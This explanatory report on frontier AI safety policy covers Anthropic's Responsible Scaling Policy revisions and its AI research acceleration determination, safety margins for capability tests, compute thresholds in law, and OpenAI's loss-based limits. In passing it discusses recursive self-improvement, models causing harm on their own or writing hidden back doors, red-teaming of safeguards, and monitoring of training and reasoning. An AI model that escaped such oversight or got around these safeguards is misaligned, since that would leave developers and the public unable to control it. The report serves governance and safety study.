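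### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The old one matched each threshold with an AI Safety Level, a numbered set of safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training models as capable as the one that needed better security.

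Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the idea of thresholds but changed what happens when a model crosses one. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations call for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, without fixing most of the safeguards in advance. Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months that estimates the danger remaining after safeguards. The CEO and a designated officer approve each report.

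Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, it had found lists of required controls too rigid for abilities nobody had seen yet, and it could not say in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Second, it argued that safety depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

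The argument about rigidity is fairly convincing. In its 2025 policy, the company said only that it expected some thresholds to require its next security level. It left the details for later, so it had no detailed list to commit to.

The argument about competitors is more troubling because every developer can use it. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would make a company lose its lead, but the new policy allows Anthropic to continue in that situation. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. These conditions will rarely hold in a close race. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports the concern that even a safety-conscious company could come to accept greater risks rather than fall behind.

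Critics have also questioned whether arguments can replace rules. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first risk report, from February, that covers automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. thezvi complains that in the second report, from August, Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the power to request an external review but had not done so. Anthropic recognises that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

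On the other hand, risk reports can reveal failures that a list of controls would hide. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the second report, says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons higher as a result. Under a system of fixed levels, a company could have recorded the classifier requirement as met throughout that period.

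### When is AI research moving twice as fast?

Anthropic considers its AI research threshold reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automated research.

Dramatic acceleration means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Doubling the growth factor would give only 18-fold growth, which is about 1.3 times the normal rate.

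Anthropic has changed the definition several times:

| Policy version | What counts as dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Effective compute of the world's best model grows about 1,000-fold in a year |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that this means progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity |
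| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |

The drop from 1,000-fold to 81-fold mostly reflects different accounting rather than a lower bar. In 2025, Anthropic estimated normal growth at 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2-fold growth in compute, 2.8-fold gains from better algorithms and threefold gains from techniques applied after pretraining. Squaring 35 gives about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The ninefold figure in the current policy is only an example and leaves out the gains from techniques applied after pretraining.

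The current version has two further conditions. Automation, as opposed to more staff or more computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones and the process keeps getting faster.

Anthropic would therefore not consider the threshold crossed if AI made research far faster than it would otherwise be but only offset a slowdown elsewhere, for example because good ideas were getting harder to find. This fits the aim of detecting a runaway process. But a company could come to depend almost entirely on AI researchers without crossing this part of the threshold, and that dependence seems dangerous in itself.

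Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In the example above, compute still grows only threefold, so better algorithms must provide the remaining 27-fold growth. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve three times as fast as usual. Researchers also need computing power for experiments to find new algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

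Cotra puts the range at four to nine times and thinks the figure today may be around ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the agreement is weak evidence because people judge their own productivity badly. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

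### Measuring the acceleration

Anthropic measures its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its estimate of how much that progress has sped up depends heavily on when the faster period is assumed to have begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports two of Anthropic's estimates. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28. The second estimate relies on a single jump over two months, so it is weak evidence of a sustained rate.

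In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have shown readers much more clearly how close the company was.

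METR then spent eleven weeks examining the question inside Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the factor was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

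Outsiders would have struggled to see this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The faster trend becomes clear only with the internal models included. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

A measured factor of 1.9 is not enough to tell whether progress has doubled, and more careful statistics might not resolve the question. The confidence interval extends well above and below 2, and the choice of method matters as much as random error. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra read the same public findings in November and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

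### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic's decision appeared in a document for investors. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires it to describe its risks to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the text changed:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
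| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an earlier acceleration in time |
| 10 November | It had determined that it met the threshold |

The company based its determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In its own evaluation, METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

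These statements are consistent because there are two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that can replace Anthropic's research staff, which this model does not seem close to doing. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress across models, which counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. A company can therefore reach the threshold before it has built a model that could replace its research staff.

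Letting expectations count is sensible because benchmark scores measure past research. By the time a trend line clearly shows a doubling, the company may have been working at the faster pace for months. But outside evaluators can examine past scores much more easily than forecasts, and a company can use a private forecast to conclude that it is below a threshold as well as that it has crossed one. Zinner notes that Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the things it would not let METR publish. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic means or how large an acceleration it expects.

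The determination has fewer automatic consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to meet at least a security standard strong enough to stop theft by governments, and to argue in detail that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable. Anthropic now recommends similar security for the industry but does not promise to meet it alone. Its plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour.

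Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of its goals in October 2026, nearly three months early, by finishing work on an automated system meant to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme.

Crossing the threshold does create one new obligation. If a risk report covers models this capable and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to an independent reviewer, who publishes an assessment. This could matter a lot, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's findings.

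Anthropic has also set itself limits outside the policy. The company has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November filing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The timing suggests a connection with the determination, but the policy did not require a pause. A pause in releases also leaves the company free to use stronger models internally, where automated research takes place.

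### Europe's risk tiers

European law puts some outside pressure on these choices. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute. The chapter covers four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

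For each risk, a developer has to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may also use estimates of risk or of a model's tendencies. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, it can use other criteria, but has to justify them. It then has to explain how it will decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

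The Code also requires developers to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions and how uncertain they are. Regulators can later compare the forecast with what happened.

Such forecasts are possible but rough. *AI and Biological Risk*, for example, predicts that AI will be able to help novices with known biological weapons by late 2025, experts with new weapons by late 2026, and novices with new weapons by early 2028. The first date closely matches the precautions OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2025. The second may be too early, since GPT-6 Astra did not reach any of OpenAI's four indicative thresholds for new biological agents in September 2026.

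AI research has been harder to forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If a well-informed forecaster can be this far off, a developer's single best guess at a date would mean little. A statement such as "a 20% chance within six months" would be much more useful, because it could justify starting on safeguards long before the threshold seems likely to be near.

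### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

At Anthropic, the CEO and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about it. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the company thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead largely by arguing that it adds little to the danger from other developers. Under the European Code, the developer also chooses its own tiers and criteria, but it has to justify them to a regulator.

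There are some good arguments for letting developers set capability thresholds. They know the most about their models, and they can change a test or a safeguard in days, while a legislature would take years. Anthropic's repeated changes to its AI research threshold show how quickly a fixed definition can become awkward to apply.

Developers gain most of the profits from a release, while people who never agreed to the risk would suffer most of the harm. Developers also judge their own work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded companies' safety practices in summer 2026. eWeek reports that Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, but that both Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety. The grades are based on evidence only up to early June and measure companies' policies, not the danger of particular models.

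Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. On enforcement, Anthropic's policy similarly proposes that third parties decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. Letting AI developers choose their own acceptable level of risk is no easier to justify than letting airlines choose their own acceptable crash rate.

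Governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is mainly a question of values, such as how many expected deaths a year a model's benefits could justify. Estimating the actual risk takes technical knowledge that most governments lack, so developers will have to do much of that work, with independent evaluators checking it.

Lawmakers have so far been more willing to define a catastrophe than to state an acceptable chance of one. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage but sets no maximum probability. Any number a government chose today would be hard to enforce, because estimates of the same danger can differ a thousandfold. A more practical first step would be to make developers publish the estimates behind their thresholds, such as how many attackers they assume and how often those attackers would succeed.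 Biosecurity and intelligence experts could then challenge each estimate without agreeing on the total.

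## How much warning do tests need to give, and how often must they be run?

A developer needs to know that a model is approaching a capability threshold early enough to have safeguards ready. Evaluators therefore test for a precursor capability, a weaker ability that they expect models to gain before the dangerous one. For example, a model that can't exploit a published software flaw is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one. When a model passes a test of the precursor, the developer prepares its safeguards or pauses training until they are ready.

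The safety margin is the gap between the capability level that triggers a test's alarm and the level that would be dangerous. Anthropic's staff have called these levels the yellow line and the red line. A model past the yellow line might be harmless, but the company could no longer rule out the dangerous ability.

### How wide the margin has to be

In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test and nobody notices until the next one. Evaluators then need time to finish testing and decide what the results mean, and engineers need time to complete the safeguards. If these delays add up to T years and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the margin has to be at least

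M = G^T

where M is the effective compute of a dangerous model divided by that of a model at the alarm level. The table allows one month for testing and deciding, which is roughly what Anthropic allowed in 2025. Its growth rates are the ninefold example in Anthropic's current policy and the 81-fold growth that would be twice that pace.

| Time between tests | Time to finish safeguards | Margin at ninefold growth | Margin at 81-fold growth |
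|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 11× | 117× |
| 3 months | 6 months | 6.2× | 39× |
| 1 month | 6 months | 4.3× | 19× |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5× | 6.2× |

Having the safeguards nearly finished in advance helps more than testing every month instead of every three months. Doubling the pace of progress squares the required margin, so a developer that is automating its own research needs either a much wider margin or safeguards it can put in place much faster.

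The calculation only works if the dangerous ability takes noticeably more effective compute than the precursor, and nobody can take that for granted.

### What a warning depends on

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists seven assumptions that evaluators make when they use tests of today's models to rule out danger from the next ones. The table paraphrases each assumption and the paper's assessment of how well it could be justified.

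| Assumption | Could evaluators justify it in 2024? |
|---|---|
| They have considered every way the next model could cause harm | Not yet for misuse, and not feasible for models acting on their own |
| Their proxy tasks measure the precursor well | Possibly for misuse, unclear for models acting on their own |
| No model can gain the dangerous ability without the precursor | Not rigorously |
| They get the model's best performance on the precursor | Possibly for misuse, unclear for models acting on their own |
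| The compute gap between precursor and danger is large enough | No |
| They track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Their forecasts are accurate | No, for lack of a track record |

Misuse is easier to assess than harm a model causes on its own, because the standard is what human attackers could do with the model. Evaluators can give themselves advantages that most attackers lack, such as a model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. A model acting on its own might find a way to cause harm that no person would think of and that may not require being good at the proxy task.

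Some precursors seem necessary. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Cybersecurity testing fits this pattern, since Claude Opus 4.6 completed on average half the steps of AISI's simulated company attack before Mythos Preview completed the whole attack. But researchers have no general method for showing that one ability must come before another.

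The compute gap is the weakest part of the argument. A precursor and a dangerous ability may both depend on a third skill, such as keeping track of a long plan, and appear together once a model has it. Models might also go from having few of the precursors to having all of them over a small increase in scale. Snell and colleagues forecast some exam abilities from models with about a quarter of the compute, but nobody has shown that this works for a dangerous ability.

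Developers have since gained some experience of how long such gaps last. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and had concluded by 1 September, six or seven months later, that Astra was Critical. The gap in biology seems to be longer. OpenAI was already taking precautions for the High level in 2025, and in September 2026 Astra met none of OpenAI's four indicative thresholds for Critical. These are the dates of companies' decisions, which depend on their tests as well as their models, but they suggest that a margin wide enough for biology could be far too narrow for hacking.

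Improvements from pretraining are fairly easy to track, but later ones are harder. In 2025, Anthropic tracked improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and agent software by calendar time because it had no metric for them.

Forecasters have more of a track record than they did in 2024. Time-horizon trends have predicted general software skill a year ahead to within a factor of two or three. But Mythos Preview reached its score on cyber benchmarks about seven months ahead of trend, which would have used up a six-month margin.

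Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them to independent experts, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". No developer can currently show this for the compute gap, so the rule would in practice halt work on the most advanced models. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the halt, because reviewers could see, for example, that a developer was relying on a sixfold gap that nobody had measured.

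### The margins developers have used

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in effective compute. That almost satisfies the formula at ninefold growth if safeguards take six months to finish.

Anthropic dropped both the three-month testing interval and the fixed buffer in October 2024. It had found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods, and one round still finished three days late. It dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large it should be.

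Testing less often to test better is a reasonable trade. The argument about the buffer is weaker, since uncertainty about how large a buffer you need is usually a reason to make it larger. Anthropic instead required its staff to show that each model was far enough below every threshold, and to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute had risen fourfold since the last assessment, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic planned to judge the fourfold rise by performance on relevant data, such as code and science.

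The time that a given rise takes is

t = 12 × ln(F) / ln(G) months

where F is the rise in effective compute and G is again the yearly growth.

| Rise in effective compute | At ninefold growth | At 35-fold growth | At 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 months | 2.3 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold | 7.6 months | 4.7 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 months | 6.0 months | 4.9 months |

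At ninefold growth a year, the six-month limit would trigger a new assessment first, while at 81-fold growth a fourfold rise would come first. The middle column uses Anthropic's 2025 estimate of normal growth, which includes a factor of three for techniques applied after pretraining. The six-month limit was meant to cover those techniques. Without them, growth is about 12-fold a year and a fourfold rise takes 6.7 months, so at the pace Anthropic expected, the two triggers would occur at about the same time.

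Version 2.2 also let the officer in charge of the policy shorten the interval for a model just below a threshold, by limiting further training to less than a fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's early warning for AI research capabilities was a checkpoint based on two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to have stronger security nearly in place, publish an update and begin testing for the full thresholds. Claude Opus 4.5 was within this range on METR's tasks in November 2025, and three months later Anthropic was struggling to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the first full threshold. An earlier model may have passed the checkpoint on Anthropic's own tasks, but the warning still seems to have been too short for the company to build good tests of that threshold.

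Version 3 of the policy dropped the effective-compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. It also has to publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research

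If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it rises ninefold in six months and 1.4-fold in 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which could be some time after staff begin using the model. Both periods are deadlines for publishing an analysis, so they don't determine how far below a threshold a test should give warning.

Google DeepMind ties its alerts more explicitly to the timing of the next test. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. In its 2026 framework, the company defines alert thresholds that should flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. This is the right principle, though the framework doesn't put a number on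 the buffer.

A model that reaches an alert threshold may be approaching a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI. The Tracked Capability Levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 instead describe abilities that could already do significant harm.

### When an ability jumps between tests

All these margins depend on a model staying between the alarm level and the danger level long enough for somebody to test it there. In the invented four-option exam from the earlier forecasting discussion, scores follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a score of 40% raises the alarm, 75% is dangerous, and the developer tests after every fourfold rise in compute.

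| Compute | Exam score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 26% | No alarm |
| 16× | 36% | No alarm |
| 64× | 80% | Already dangerous |

The score passes 40% at 19 times the original compute and 75% at 54 times, a gap of 2.8-fold. Tests run at every fourfold increase in compute can miss that gap. If the developer tested after every doubling, it would catch the model at 32 times the original compute, with a score of 56%. That would leave about three months before the model reached the danger level if compute grew ninefold a year, or six weeks if it grew 81-fold.

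Lowering the alarm to 30% would also work, because it would widen the gap to 5.1-fold, and a test at every fourfold rise would always fall within it. But if the ability went from nothing to dangerous within a single interval, no alarm level on this exam would help. The developer would need a different precursor or a finer measure, such as the rate of very rare successes.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, points out that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The post concludes that the risk from a model could change over a threefold increase or less, so it favors OpenAI's plan of the time over Anthropic's. OpenAI's plan, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, was to test its frontier models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training.

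The evidence for the shorter interval comes from small models early in training, so it doesn't show that a dangerous ability would emerge as quickly in a frontier model. No one has ruled this out, though, and automated tests are cheap enough to run at every doubling.

### Testing before training is finished

A new model may use many times the effective compute of the last one, so a developer that wants to test at every doubling has to test during training. The rule about pausing training in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also depended on monitoring during pretraining, because Anthropic had to notice when a new model caught up with one that needed stronger security.

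Reinforcement learning needs separate checks because it can add abilities that pretraining loss does not reflect, and the model may be acting in a computer environment while it learns. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale.

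This is close to what Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023. Smaller runs are good for finding faults in sandboxes and monitoring, but less reliable for finding new abilities.

The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for making such checks routine by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies produce. OpenAI calls this a "north star" and acknowledges that equally rigorous safety cases are hard to make for AI because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity.

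*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how a training run would be reviewed. The training team has to explain how it will avoid rewarding bad behaviour, contain the model and detect problems. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

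Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This may be the most useful rule, because the run stops even if a busy team does nothing. OpenAI would also reportedly need a plan for pausing every affected run if a newly discovered flaw undermined the safety case. The company was still introducing these guidelines internally in September.

The guidelines mostly concern whether a model might misbehave during training and whether anyone would notice. A training run could meet all of them even if the model passed a capability threshold between two tests, so developers also need to test capabilities regularly.

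Developers also have to decide whether to test before their own staff use a model. Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, except in low-risk cases such as deployment to small groups of trusted testers. It may run parts of the process earlier. OpenAI treats internal use as a separate stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes for models in research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and protections against large-scale misuse for external deployment.

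The deadline for testing depends on the threat. A novice who wants to make a virus usually can't use a model until the developer releases it, so testing just before release may be early enough if the weights are secure. Automated AI research and sabotage happen mainly inside the company, so if a developer waits until release to test for them, its staff may already have used the model for months.

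### What wide margins cost

An early alarm will often be false. On the invented exam, a model that is only guessing scores 25% on average. If the exam has 100 questions and the alarm is set at 30%, a guessing model will set it off by luck about 15% of the time. With 1,000 questions, it almost never will.

Making a test longer doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs that it could survive and copy itself without human help. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that these abilities did not require such safeguards at the levels it had first considered, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. If a model had crossed the original threshold, the company would have adopted safeguards it later thought unnecessary.

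A safety margin can also bring in restrictions before they are needed. At ninefold annual growth, a sixfold margin puts safeguards in place almost ten months before the danger, if the trend holds. If the people who design the test, set the alarm and choose the testing interval each add a threefold margin independently, the total is 27-fold, or 18 months. During that time, filters might block biologists' legitimate questions. This could still be worthwhile for a catastrophic risk, but the developer should know how much margin it has added.

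If crossing a threshold would be expensive, a developer has more incentive to redefine it as its model gets closer. Google DeepMind may update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. That is sensible when the original threshold was too sensitive, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had changed it for that reason or for convenience. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

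Other developers have changed their rules at similar moments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI as rewriting an outdated rulebook just as it was preparing for a model that might be Critical. Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold three times in 2026. The companies may have made these changes simply because the old rules were awkward to apply. Both later concluded that they had crossed the thresholds in question, so the pressure did not stop them from reporting it.

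Developers can reduce all these drawbacks by tying less disruptive responses to early alarms and more disruptive ones to later alarms. If a model passes a test for a distant precursor of a dangerous capability, the developer might run harder tests and start security work, but pause training only on stronger evidence. False alarms would then disrupt less work, and the developer would have less reason to dispute them. The developer should also decide in advance what evidence would justify changing an alarm's definition and, if it changes one, publish the model's result under both the old and new definitions.

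## Can training compute or pretraining loss replace capability thresholds?

A developer with a general measure of how capable a model is could examine or hold back every model above a certain level without knowing what specific dangers each might pose. The measure could also be available early, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts and can forecast the pretraining loss it will reach. Lawmakers already use training compute as such a measure, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss.

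### Compute thresholds in law

Three laws on advanced AI apply to a model once its training compute passes a fixed number of operations.

| Law | Operations | What passing the number triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, then testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A transparency report at release and incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework |
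| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

The two American laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws use a compute threshold to trigger duties to test, document and report, so legislators don't have to list every dangerous ability in advance. None of the laws forbids a model because of its compute.

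The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm across the EU. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model that used less compute but is just as capable.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and only well-funded developers can afford the largest runs, so the rules mostly don't affect small companies and universities. Compute is also easy to measure. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of full speed. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run passes 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates could do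 the same calculation without seeing the model.

Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They don't think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that training compute works well even as a filter, because the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. For example, the much smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023, a year after Falcon's release. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10²³, roughly a fifth as many.

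Better algorithms and data account for much of this. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, then after three years a developer needs only about 1/22 of the compute for the same result. A model that would once have taken 10²⁶ operations then takes about 4.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the European and American compute thresholds.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gives it some of the large model's abilities for a fraction of the compute. The EU partly accounts for this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Inference compute is harder to account for because users can use more of it after training without changing the model's training compute.

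The American compute thresholds may already miss important models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California would therefore not count them as frontier models or require transparency reports for them. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, and its other duties under the law apply if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But a less careful developer could deliberately keep all its models below it.

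Legislators could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. But the rules would then cover many more developers, and some of the newly covered models would have abilities that had proved harmless in earlier ones. Hooker suggests adjusting the threshold as the field changes and combining it with other measures of risk. That seems better than a fixed threshold, though developers planning a training run would find it harder to know which rules will apply.

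### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss avoids one of these problems. When a better algorithm reduces the compute needed to train a model, counting operations makes the model look weaker than it is, but measuring loss does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is much better than compute alone for this reason.

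Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November 2026, although he expected them to help competitors. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company had tracked loss privately since at least 2019. The published figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and measure how well each predicts OpenAI's internal code, which the company keeps out of training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them.

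| Model | Loss | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | Under 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

The values are low because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

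Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program can use a good predictor to store text in less space, because a token that the predictor rated as likely takes very few bits. A model with a loss of 0.99 could store OpenAI's code in about 1.43 bits per token, and one with a loss of 0.76 in about 1.10. He argues that most of the surprising abilities of recent years came from better compression, and that developers then used other methods to make use of them.

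On this view, loss has a big advantage over benchmarks because models soon saturate benchmarks. If better compression produces new abilities, a further fall in loss is a reason to expect more of them, including abilities that no test measures. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he can't say what they will be.

### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, and developers would move on to the next limit once they reached it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

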